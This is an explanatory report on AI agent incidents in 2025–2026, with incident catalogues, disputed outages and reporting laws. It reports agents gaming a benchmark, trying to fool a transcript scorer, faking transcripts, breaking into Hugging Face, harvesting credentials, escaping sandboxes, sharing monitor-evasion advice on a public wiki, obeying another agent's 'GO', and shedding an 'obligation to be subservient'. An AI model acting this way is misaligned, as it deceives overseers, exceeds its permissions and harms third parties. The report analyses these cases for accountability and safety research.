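The events began with impossible tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be beaten using the intended flaw, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks. That is more than 198, but both figures could be right if models had "solved" some impossible tasks by breaking the rules, since OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag and not how the agent got it.

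Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without attacking the target. They would have passed if they had submitted those flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They didn't know that OpenAI had never switched that check on, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it, and they broke into Hugging Face largely as part of that search.

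OpenAI describes the attack mainly as agents looking up solutions online, while METR thinks they were more interested in learning how the scorer worked. METR's explanation better fits the fact that most of the agents already had their answers. It is also somewhat more worrying, because an agent that wants to fool the scorer is trying to deceive the people who rely on the score.

Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test system became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training rewarded some of them. In one case, an agent that OpenAI had asked to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, some of it while the first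 message board was active.

Once agents could read each other's messages, they picked up goals unrelated to their own tasks. One agent recognised that Hugging Face was outside its assignment and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused, and a few destroyed data to stop others from publishing it. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined in.

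This case doesn't fit neatly into the four causes of dangerous actions that Anthropic listed, described earlier. Most of the agents' reasoning was about passing the test, which looks like an extreme form of overeagerness. But OpenAI also found agents that had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group, which is closer to a misaligned model pursuing its own goal.

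Investigators who distrust an agent's report would normally check it against the transcript, but some of these agents had begun to falsify their transcripts too. This weakens the evidence about their motives. The agents believed a scorer would read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to fake them. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. All the fakes it found were small tests that were easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better ones.

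METR's team also spent only six days on site with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read. It gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, which excluded the later attack on its own systems. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thought these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. The main facts still seem solid, because Hugging Face reconstructed the break-in from its own records before OpenAI's role was known.

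### A German wiki and other websites

The best-known later case also involved a message board, this time on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents used it to share test answers and advice on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives about 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves.

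Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and an agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The known damage is the unwanted text that filled a nearly abandoned wiki and the time moderators spent removing it.

The public learned of the edits only because an outside research group, the Nightingale Collective, found them in late August. Reuters broke the story at the start of September, more than three months after the edits began. The researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company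 said it hadn't disclosed the case because it resembled ones it had already shared.

No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki case. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe kind. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the case but wouldn't say when.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes more sites found as the search for traces continued. Agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. They also used other people's access keys to download figures from the FBI's public crime statistics site, and exposed one person's key in a log that anyone could read. The researchers stressed that the statistics are public and that the agents only got around a restriction on automated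 visitors, rather than breaking into a private FBI database. Reuters adds wikis about puzzle games, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers and an old hobbyist site about text-editing software.

OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web, so unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, they hadn't escaped from anything. They seem to have done little damage on any one site. But they were harder for OpenAI to notice, since a visit to an obscure wiki looks much like ordinary research.

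### The Medicare portal and the 19 cases

In June an OpenAI agent entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay of about three months matters more here than on the wiki, because an agency that doesn't know about a breach can't check what an agent saw or warn the people whose records it holds.

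After the wiki story, OpenAI promised rules for deciding which incidents to publish. On 16 September it released the first six cases under those rules, along with a new process for staff to report problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one case, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

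By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. This may be because its agents behaved unusually badly in those two months, or because OpenAI has searched that period most closely since the Hugging Face attack.

| Case | Start | How it came to light | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | private data and code copied, credentials taken, servers rebuilt |
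| DseWiki | mid-May | outside researchers, early September | at least 15,000 unwanted edits |
| Medicare portal | June | the government learned in September | minor direct effects, according to the prime minister |

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic said its models had also escaped a testing sandbox. Anthropic later published more details. Both companies blamed small operational mistakes that gave agents access to the internet, and tasks so hard that agents turned to cheating. An escape counts as a mishap here only if it harmed somebody, so these incidents add more to the evidence about causes than to the total damage. By 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting that many AI and security experts questioned both companies' practices.

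### Why these cases differ from a deleted database

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had far more access than its job required, through a token that was already on its owner's machine. It didn't have to break into anything. OpenAI had deliberately given the ExploitGym agents very little access, but they expanded it themselves, first inside OpenAI and then at Hugging Face. Their permissions on 7 July would have given almost no idea of what they could access on 12 July, which complicates any claim that limited permissions kept the harm from agents small.

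Hugging Face also hadn't chosen to run these agents, so it had no settings to change or approval prompt to refuse, and it depended on the same defences it would use against a criminal. By contrast, Jer Crane could have used a narrower token, and Alexey Grigorev could have refused the "destroy" command. The closest earlier case is that of Scott Shambaugh, whom a stranger's agent attacked in a blog post.

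Recovery is also different, because a backup restores deleted data but can't undo copying. Hugging Face could make the stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but it can't be sure that every copy of the private files is gone.

### Was it a warning shot?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It sees the attack as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and do dangerous things that no human directed. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

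SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the main lessons are old ones, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code, and that only the attacker's speed and independence were new. That probably understates the agents' skill, since they found several previously unreported flaws. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the gaps in monitoring and governance that let OpenAI miss the early signs.

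OpenAI's own tests partly support IANS. When it gave the models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That second result makes the monitoring look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. But the alert on 27 June came without those improvements. If the attack was a warning shot, OpenAI had already received at least two smaller ones, in that alert and in the server crash a week later. It let the test continue after the alert and resumed testing three days after the crash.

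This disagreement could also affect whether a forecasting platform counts such an event. If an attack like this one had caused a billion dollars in damage, a judge who accepted IANS's reading would have had a reason to exclude it under Metaculus's negligence rule.

OpenAI responded in August by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reported that the pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. The company also began to monitor the written reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever they use tools in training or testing, and made this monitoring a requirement. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

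On 20 September, less than four weeks after publishing these measures, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had again gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause lasted until 1 October, and the company's most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection.

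## Were agents really the cause of the outages blamed on them?

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had records that tied the July break-in to OpenAI's agents. The evidence in many other cases is much weaker. In three of them, journalists or their sources blamed AI, but the organisations involved gave a different explanation. The three cases were an AWS tool that stopped working in part of China in December 2025, a season of a Swedish reality show that disappeared in October 2026, and a series of US outages in November 2026 that disrupted flights, banks, email and an intelligence agency's network. The US outages affected far more people than any mishap described so far, so counting them as agent mishaps would change the overall record.

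### A test of cause

Much of the dispute over whether an agent caused an outage depends on whether the outage would have happened without the agent's choice and whether a person approved the step that caused it.

An agent was a cause of an outage if, with the same task, access and backups, the outage wouldn't have happened without the agent's harmful step. At PocketOS, the database would have survived without that step, so the agent's choice was a cause. The database would also have survived if Crane's token had worked only for web domains, which makes the token's broad access a cause too. Most accidents have several causes in this sense, so showing that somebody set up the access badly doesn't show that the agent wasn't a cause.

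Wang and colleagues use a similar comparison to test the causes that incident reports name. They build each incident twice, with and without the hazard that the report blames, and compare how often agents cause harm. In their version of the Replit accident, agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions when the software's tests used the live database, and in none of 15 sessions when the tests used a temporary one. Running tests on the live database was clearly a cause, but the agent's choices mattered too, since the records survived in about half of the sessions with that setup.

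An incident can still count as an agent mishap if a person approved the agent's action, as Grigorev did at DataTalks.Club, but not if a person carried out the harmful step, as happened at Meta.

### Kiro and the AWS interruption

The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and that AWS had written an internal report on the cause but never released it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the central claim, that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment", meaning the cloud resources that a piece of software runs on. One of the four people said that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention", and called the results "small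 but entirely foreseeable".

In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but the engineers didn't require that in this case.

In a reply published the next day, Amazon blamed "user error", a misconfigured role (a set of AWS permissions), and wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. The interruption was limited to one of 39 regions and to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, the company also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes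 were more common with them.

An engineer with the same role *could* have deleted the environment, which is Amazon's point, but the test is whether one *would* have. Deleting a live environment is drastic, and most engineers would probably have tried a smaller repair first. We can't be sure, because Amazon hasn't explained what the problem was. But Amazon doesn't mention the deletion in its reply, let alone deny that Kiro carried it out, and by calling the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, it concedes that they were involved.

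If the newspaper's account of the deletion is right, this was an agent mishap, and the misconfigured role was a second cause. It isn't clear whether anyone approved the deletion. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The internal report, or a log of Kiro's commands and the engineer's answers, could settle the matter. Amazon's main remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production, fits both accounts because a reviewer can catch a bad plan from a person or an agent.

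The two sides also disagree about a second incident. In its reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the Financial Times quotes Amazon as saying the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system. In that case, though, Amazon is disputing how serious the incident was rather than whether it happened.

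Even on the worst reading, the harm in December was small. Customers' servers and databases kept running, and the Financial Times itself considered both incidents far less severe than a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that took ChatGPT and other services offline.

### The Swedish reality show

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the story, in which unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server holding the edited episodes, and that hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it didn't know of any AI involvement.

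TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

TV4's denial is more definite than Amazon's because it rules out any AI involvement, whereas "user error" at Amazon could include giving an agent too much access. A broadcaster also has less reason than Amazon to protect a coding agent's reputation, and TV4's programme director spoke under her own name, unlike Aftonbladet's sources. Neither Priestley nor Örn explains what the person did wrong or why the sources thought an agent was responsible. But based on the public evidence, this case doesn't belong in a list of agent mishaps.

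The original story spread anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated it in the headline. In Vice, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup in the line under the headline, but the article still says an AI agent deleted the season. It opens with the PocketOS deletion and adds that "it happened again". The PocketOS deletion was real and widely known, which seems to have made this story easier to believe.

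### The outages of November 2026

The US outages began on Thursday 12 November, when more than 450 million Microsoft 365 users couldn't send or receive email, according to *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026). The next day, a communications failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights nationwide. *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights that day and that the Microsoft disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. The table lists the main failures with the most specific explanation reported for each.

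| Date | What failed | Reported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365 email | a latent defect, apparently from July |
| 13 November | FAA communications | none confirmed; the FAA paused router installations afterwards |
| 16 November | transactions at JPMorgan Chase | a software bug |
| 17 November | the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | a botched security patch, according to a senator's office |
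| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | an internal update |

The theory connecting these failures to AI comes mainly from a Washington Sun report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, writes that the newspaper had three sources familiar with private talks in Congress. They said Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that banks and agencies were using AI models to find security flaws in their own systems. By their account, the organisations felt they had to fix each flaw quickly because attackers have similar models, so they installed many patches at once, which temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

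Some of this is well supported. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, roughly eight times as many as a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's model Mythos had exposed. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to the NSA failure and the banking outages. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, also blamed "a deluge of patches" for some of the outages, though his company benefits when customers worry about security.

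None of this shows that patches caused all the outages. Administration officials said the outages weren't connected. Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rates the Washington Sun's claim "misleading" because explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. It calls the broader idea, that AI-driven patching is overwhelming old systems, unproven.

The accounts may conflict less than that rating implies. Most of the companies blamed upgrades that went wrong, and a security patch is a kind of upgrade. A patch could also have introduced a "software bug". But a fault that had been in Microsoft's software since July doesn't look like the result of a rushed fix that week, and a router installation is even harder to explain this way. Age is another possible cause. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official whom McMillan quotes, described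 the FAA's systems as "ancient". A theory that fits the banks and the NSA may not fit the FAA, whose failure grounded the flights.

Even if the Washington Sun was right about every outage, AI would have been a cause only in a loose sense, because without the newly found flaws there would have been no rush to patch them. People decided how many patches to install, how quickly, and how much to test them first, and then installed them. No agent took the harmful step, so these outages were not agent mishaps.

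This picture could still change, because nobody has published a list of which outages involved security patches, which of those patches fixed flaws found by AI, or who wrote the patches. Forlini also asks whether the AI tools exaggerated how serious the flaws were, or recommended large batches of changes that people approved without proper checks. Either would mean that the AI gave worse advice, but not that an agent made the changes. If an agent installed a patch itself, even with a person's approval, that outage would need to be judged separately.

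A full account would also consider what would have happened without the patches. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared them to repairs on a cracked bridge, which stop traffic but may prevent a collapse. If attackers would otherwise have used the same flaws to break into a bank, a few hours without transactions may have done less harm than the break-in.

### Why the blame goes wrong in both directions

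Headline writers have good reasons to prefer an agent as the explanation. "AI deletes TV season" is a better story than "backup fails", and a reporter on a deadline often has only an unnamed source and a company that won't comment. Reporters had even less information in November, when Nissen (2026), in *Is it AI?*, noted that companies had released too few details for consumers to work out an explanation. On 17 November, a Fortune headline described Americans' bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". A day later, Forlini reported in the same magazine that officials had ruled out a coordinated cyberattack and that AI's role was to find the flaws.

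Companies have reasons to blame human error rather than the agent. Amazon sells Kiro, and if an engineer's settings caused the interruption, other customers can keep using the product and check their own settings. "Human error" is also nearly always partly true, because someone gave the agent its access, so a company can use that description without lying even when the agent chose the harmful command.

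The two biases don't simply cancel out, because one is much easier to detect. When a newspaper wrongly blames an agent, the organisation involved has a strong reason to correct the story, and outsiders can compare the two versions. Wang and colleagues did this for 253 reports and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model name. Sources contradicted only two reports outright, including the Swedish one. But when a company records an agent's mistake as an employee's, there may be no public report to check. The Kiro dispute became public only because four people talked to a newspaper.

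## How many mishaps are known, and what do the counts leave out?

The most carefully checked public catalogue contains 62 cases since January 2025 in which an agent caused real harm without an attacker. The true number is higher, because many accidents never become public. The catalogue also can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without trouble in the same period.

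### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, for events disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. They included an event only if they could open a source and quote a passage that described what happened, and they set aside another 52 leads without a usable source. Each record is therefore based on a claim somebody made, and some of its details may be false.

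Most of the 487 records aren't mishaps. In 69, the AI was the target of the problem rather than its cause, and in 36, a person acted on what an AI had written, as happened at Meta. An agent acted in 380, but 44 of those involved physical machines that don't run on generative AI. Of the remaining 336, in which a generative agent acted, 81 (24%) caused someone real harm, and 34 of those 81 had no attacker.

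The 24% is a share of published records, so it depends on who publishes, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading it as a failure rate. The largest source, Embrace The Red, the site where Johann Rehberger wrote about the normalization of deviance, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realized harm. Without those records the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

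The registry can mislead in the same way about approval prompts. Somebody suffered harm in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems, but in only 8% of those about systems that wait for approval. Research demonstrations and flaws that researchers reported to vendors almost never involve harm, and they make up 92% of the records on systems that wait for approval, against 44% for fully autonomous ones. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this difference across the whole registry, the gap shrank to 45% against 41%. Even the adjusted figures are based on very few accidents with systems that wait for approval, so they don't show whether approval helps.

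Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports, which first appeared between January 2025 and October 2026. Their AI agents compared each report with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own investigation or the victim's account. The agents confirmed 168 reports as recorded and another 76 after a correction. Sources contradicted 2 reports, and 7 remained unconfirmed.

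Fewer than 4% of the reports therefore failed the check, which suggests that outright false stories are not the main weakness of the public record. But sometimes the best source is the victim's own post, and then the check confirms only that the victim made the claim, not that the agent's log supports it.

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 met the conditions for a rebuild. The main condition was that an action the agent chose had caused the harm. The 199 include attacks and tests as well as accidents.

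| Kind of evidence | Incidents | What most of them were |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | accidents (62 had no attacker) |
| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products | 89 | prompt injection (76 cases) |
| AI companies' own evaluations | 28 | agents that went beyond their task |
| Threat reports | 10 | attack campaigns against agents |

Data loss was the most common harm in the wild, with 32 of the 72 cases. Leaks and escapes from containment accounted for 10 each. The most common cause was a wrong target (23 cases), as at PocketOS, followed by a high-impact step that nobody had to confirm (21). AI models assigned these labels. When another model relabelled the 72 cases, its labels for whether there was an attacker matched the originals in 66, so the figure of 62 could be off by a few.

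Only 2 of the 72 cases of harm in the wild were prompt injection, although it dominates the demonstrated attacks. Security researchers look for attacks because they can publish new ones, and the vendor can often fix the flaw before a criminal uses it. They have little reason to demonstrate that an agent might delete the wrong folder. But victims are more likely to notice that a database has been emptied than that it has been copied, and 44 of the 89 demonstrated attacks disclosed data. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that accidents cause most of the known harm from agents, but weaker evidence that prompt injection does little harm.

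The two catalogues differ in how much of the harm involved attackers. Accidents make up 86% of the cases with harm in the wild in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, but 42% of the realized harm in the registry. The difference probably comes mostly from their inclusion rules. Wang and colleagues put attack campaigns in a separate group and left out agents whose owners were malicious, while Kumar and colleagues included misuse. The totals can't be added together because both catalogues contain many of the same events, such as the Replit deletion.

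Other counting rules give very different totals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases because it is limited to agents that took steps clearly against the user's intention, which excludes many honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and Biswas, who found 547 operational safety failures in 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools. Developers file issues to get problems fixed, so these issues include many accidents too small or too dull for a news story.

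### The missing denominator

We can't calculate how often agents cause harm from the catalogues, because they list only some of the harmful events and don't record the total number of tasks.

The second number must be very large. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own internal coding agents in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and had Claude classify them. Of these, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Most were presumably harmless, since sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible. The figure is a rough measure of how often an agent has the chance to make a permanent mistake, not how often it makes one. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some of the actions were real or part of a simulation.

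The research group Transluce calculated a rate for a different problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, it examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely overstated their success in 1.8% of them. Because Transluce also counted the sessions where nothing went wrong, it could repeat the measurement later to see whether agents had improved. But the sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so they may not resemble ordinary use. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which an agent weakened a review of its own work.

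Even a random sample of 8,600 sessions would be too small to measure how often the accidents in the catalogues happen. If no agent in the sample deleted a database, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,900 sessions, at 95% confidence. At that rate, agents would delete thousands of databases in tens of millions of sessions. Only the companies that run the agents have enough data to measure something this rare, and they may not learn what happened on a customer's server after the agent's command ran.

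### How incidents can double while agents get safer

The number of public incidents equals the number of tasks times the accidents per task times the share of accidents that become public. All three can change at once. In this invented example, people give agents four times as many tasks in the second half of a year, and the agents become half as likely to cause an accident on each task.

| | First half | Second half |
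|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 400 million |
| Accidents per million tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Accidents | 200 | 400 |
| Share that become public | 10% | 10% |
| Public incidents | 20 | 40 |

Public incidents can double even as each task becomes safer. Suppose the number of tasks grows so fast that accidents rise from 200 in the first half of a period to 400 in the second, despite a lower accident rate per task. If 10% of accidents become public in both halves, the public count rises from 20 to 40. If journalists grow more interested and the share rises to 20% in the second half, the count rises to 80. If they lose interest and the share falls to 5%, the count stays at 20, hiding the doubling of accidents.

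Fast growth in use is realistic. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. It later found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

Wang and colleagues counted 63 eligible incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, an increase from about 5 to nearly 14 per month. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, a roughly sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59.

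The count could have risen sevenfold even if agents' accident rate stayed the same. This would happen if people gave agents three and a half times as many tasks and accidents were twice as likely to become public. Some of the growth may also come from AI companies disclosing more of their own tests. About 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker were neither harm in the wild nor researchers' demonstrations, and nearly all of those probably came from company evaluations.

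A developer deciding whether to use an agent should care about the rate, but the forecasts of a billion-dollar accident depend on the total. In the example, the agents become safer, but the number of accidents that might turn into a disaster still doubles.

### Accidents that nobody reports

Some users don't report a mishap because they never learn of it. In Zhong and colleagues' study of file damage, most agents carried on as if they had done nothing harmful, so a user who trusted one would see nothing to report. Other users notice the damage and restore a backup without reporting it. A company may keep an accident quiet to protect its reputation. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) write in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that customers of their security company, Cyera, describe problems with leaks and access controls more often than the public record suggests.

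Wang and colleagues collected 53 incidents involving Anthropic's products, 50 involving OpenAI's and 22 involving Google's. They think these numbers probably reflect how many users each company has and how openly those users report problems. A company with a public bug tracker can therefore look worse than one that handles complaints privately. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, so they may have missed accidents reported in other languages.

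These gaps probably hide small, internal accidents more than large ones. An engineer can quietly restore a test database, but the loss of thousands of customers' bookings is hard to hide. Even so, harm to outsiders isn't always visible. The Australian government didn't learn that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal until about three months later.

The totals also don't measure the size of the harm. Kumar and colleagues give each event one record, whether it affected one person or thousands. They left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources gave a figure.

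### Company surveys and vendor tallies

Surveys can pick up accidents that companies never published. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (The News International, 2026) describes a Harris Poll survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, conducted for the AI software company Dataiku. Of these officers, 31%, or about 212, had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. If only a third of those 212 had seen something that Wang and colleagues would count as harm, and each worked for a different company, their cases would roughly equal the 72 public cases worldwide. This is decent evidence that most incidents stay private, though the survey can't establish how many there were.

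Other surveys give much higher figures. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the research firm EMA. *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (Economist Enterprise, 2026), supported by the data-security company Rubrik, reports that 98% of organisations have had a disruptive agent incident.

The figures range from 31% to 98% and depend heavily on the question asked. An agent that opens the wrong file has acted out of scope, but it may not have harmed anyone. Respondents also answer from memory, and nobody checks their answers against a log. The sponsors often sell products meant to solve the problem, so they have a reason to prefer a broad question.

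A survey for IBM offers some evidence on whether organisations treat failures as warnings, though it asked about AI incidents in general and didn't count agent mishaps. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that four in five of the 3,221 executives surveyed said an incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Only 40% of those organisations had changed their AI policy in response.

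Survey results can even end up among the incidents. The OECD's incident monitor has a page on another piece of Rubrik research, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), although the page notes that the article it is based on reports no actual harm. A count of pages in such a monitor is therefore partly a count of press coverage.

Halamish and Tokarev used the OECD's data as one of their sources. They began with 7,246 records, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases, of which 188 had no outside attacker. Those 188 are about three times the 62 in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, but the numbers are hard to interpret because the 188 are described in one place as cases of direct harm to an organisation and in another as cases that involved production systems. The paper's three categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344.

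The tally also lists three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop seems to have run up a $47,000 bill, so it may count one story more than once. It describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Jer Crane had announced a month earlier that Railway had recovered it.

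## How far did the harm fall short of a disaster?

Counting incidents gives Operator's $31.43 grocery order the same weight as the break-in at Hugging Face, so comparing them with a disaster requires measuring the harm. The public record shows no deaths from the mishaps described so far, and the largest loss with a dollar figure is about $50,000. A financial loss must exceed $1 billion to count as a catastrophe under California and New York law. But nobody has published the cost of the most serious cases, and some alarming behaviour ranks very low when harm is measured in money.

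### What the laws count

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that one of these models will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

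The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This list could exclude even a very expensive accident. Suppose that, in a much larger version of the PocketOS deletion, a coding agent mistakes a production database for a test copy and destroys records worth $2 billion. The loss would be twice SB 53's threshold, but the agent wouldn't have helped anyone build a weapon, and its mistake wouldn't obviously be a cyberattack or an escape from control.

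Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A single injury can therefore be enough to require a report, but property damage alone must exceed $1 billion.

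The remaining kind requires no harm. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and rule on share prices, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Senate's current text (2026).

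In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI might have had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face in California, New York or Illinois, which all define critical safety incidents identically. The attack had injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the hardest requirement of that category to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk. They were also unsure about deception, because nobody had yet published evidence that the agents hid what they were doing.

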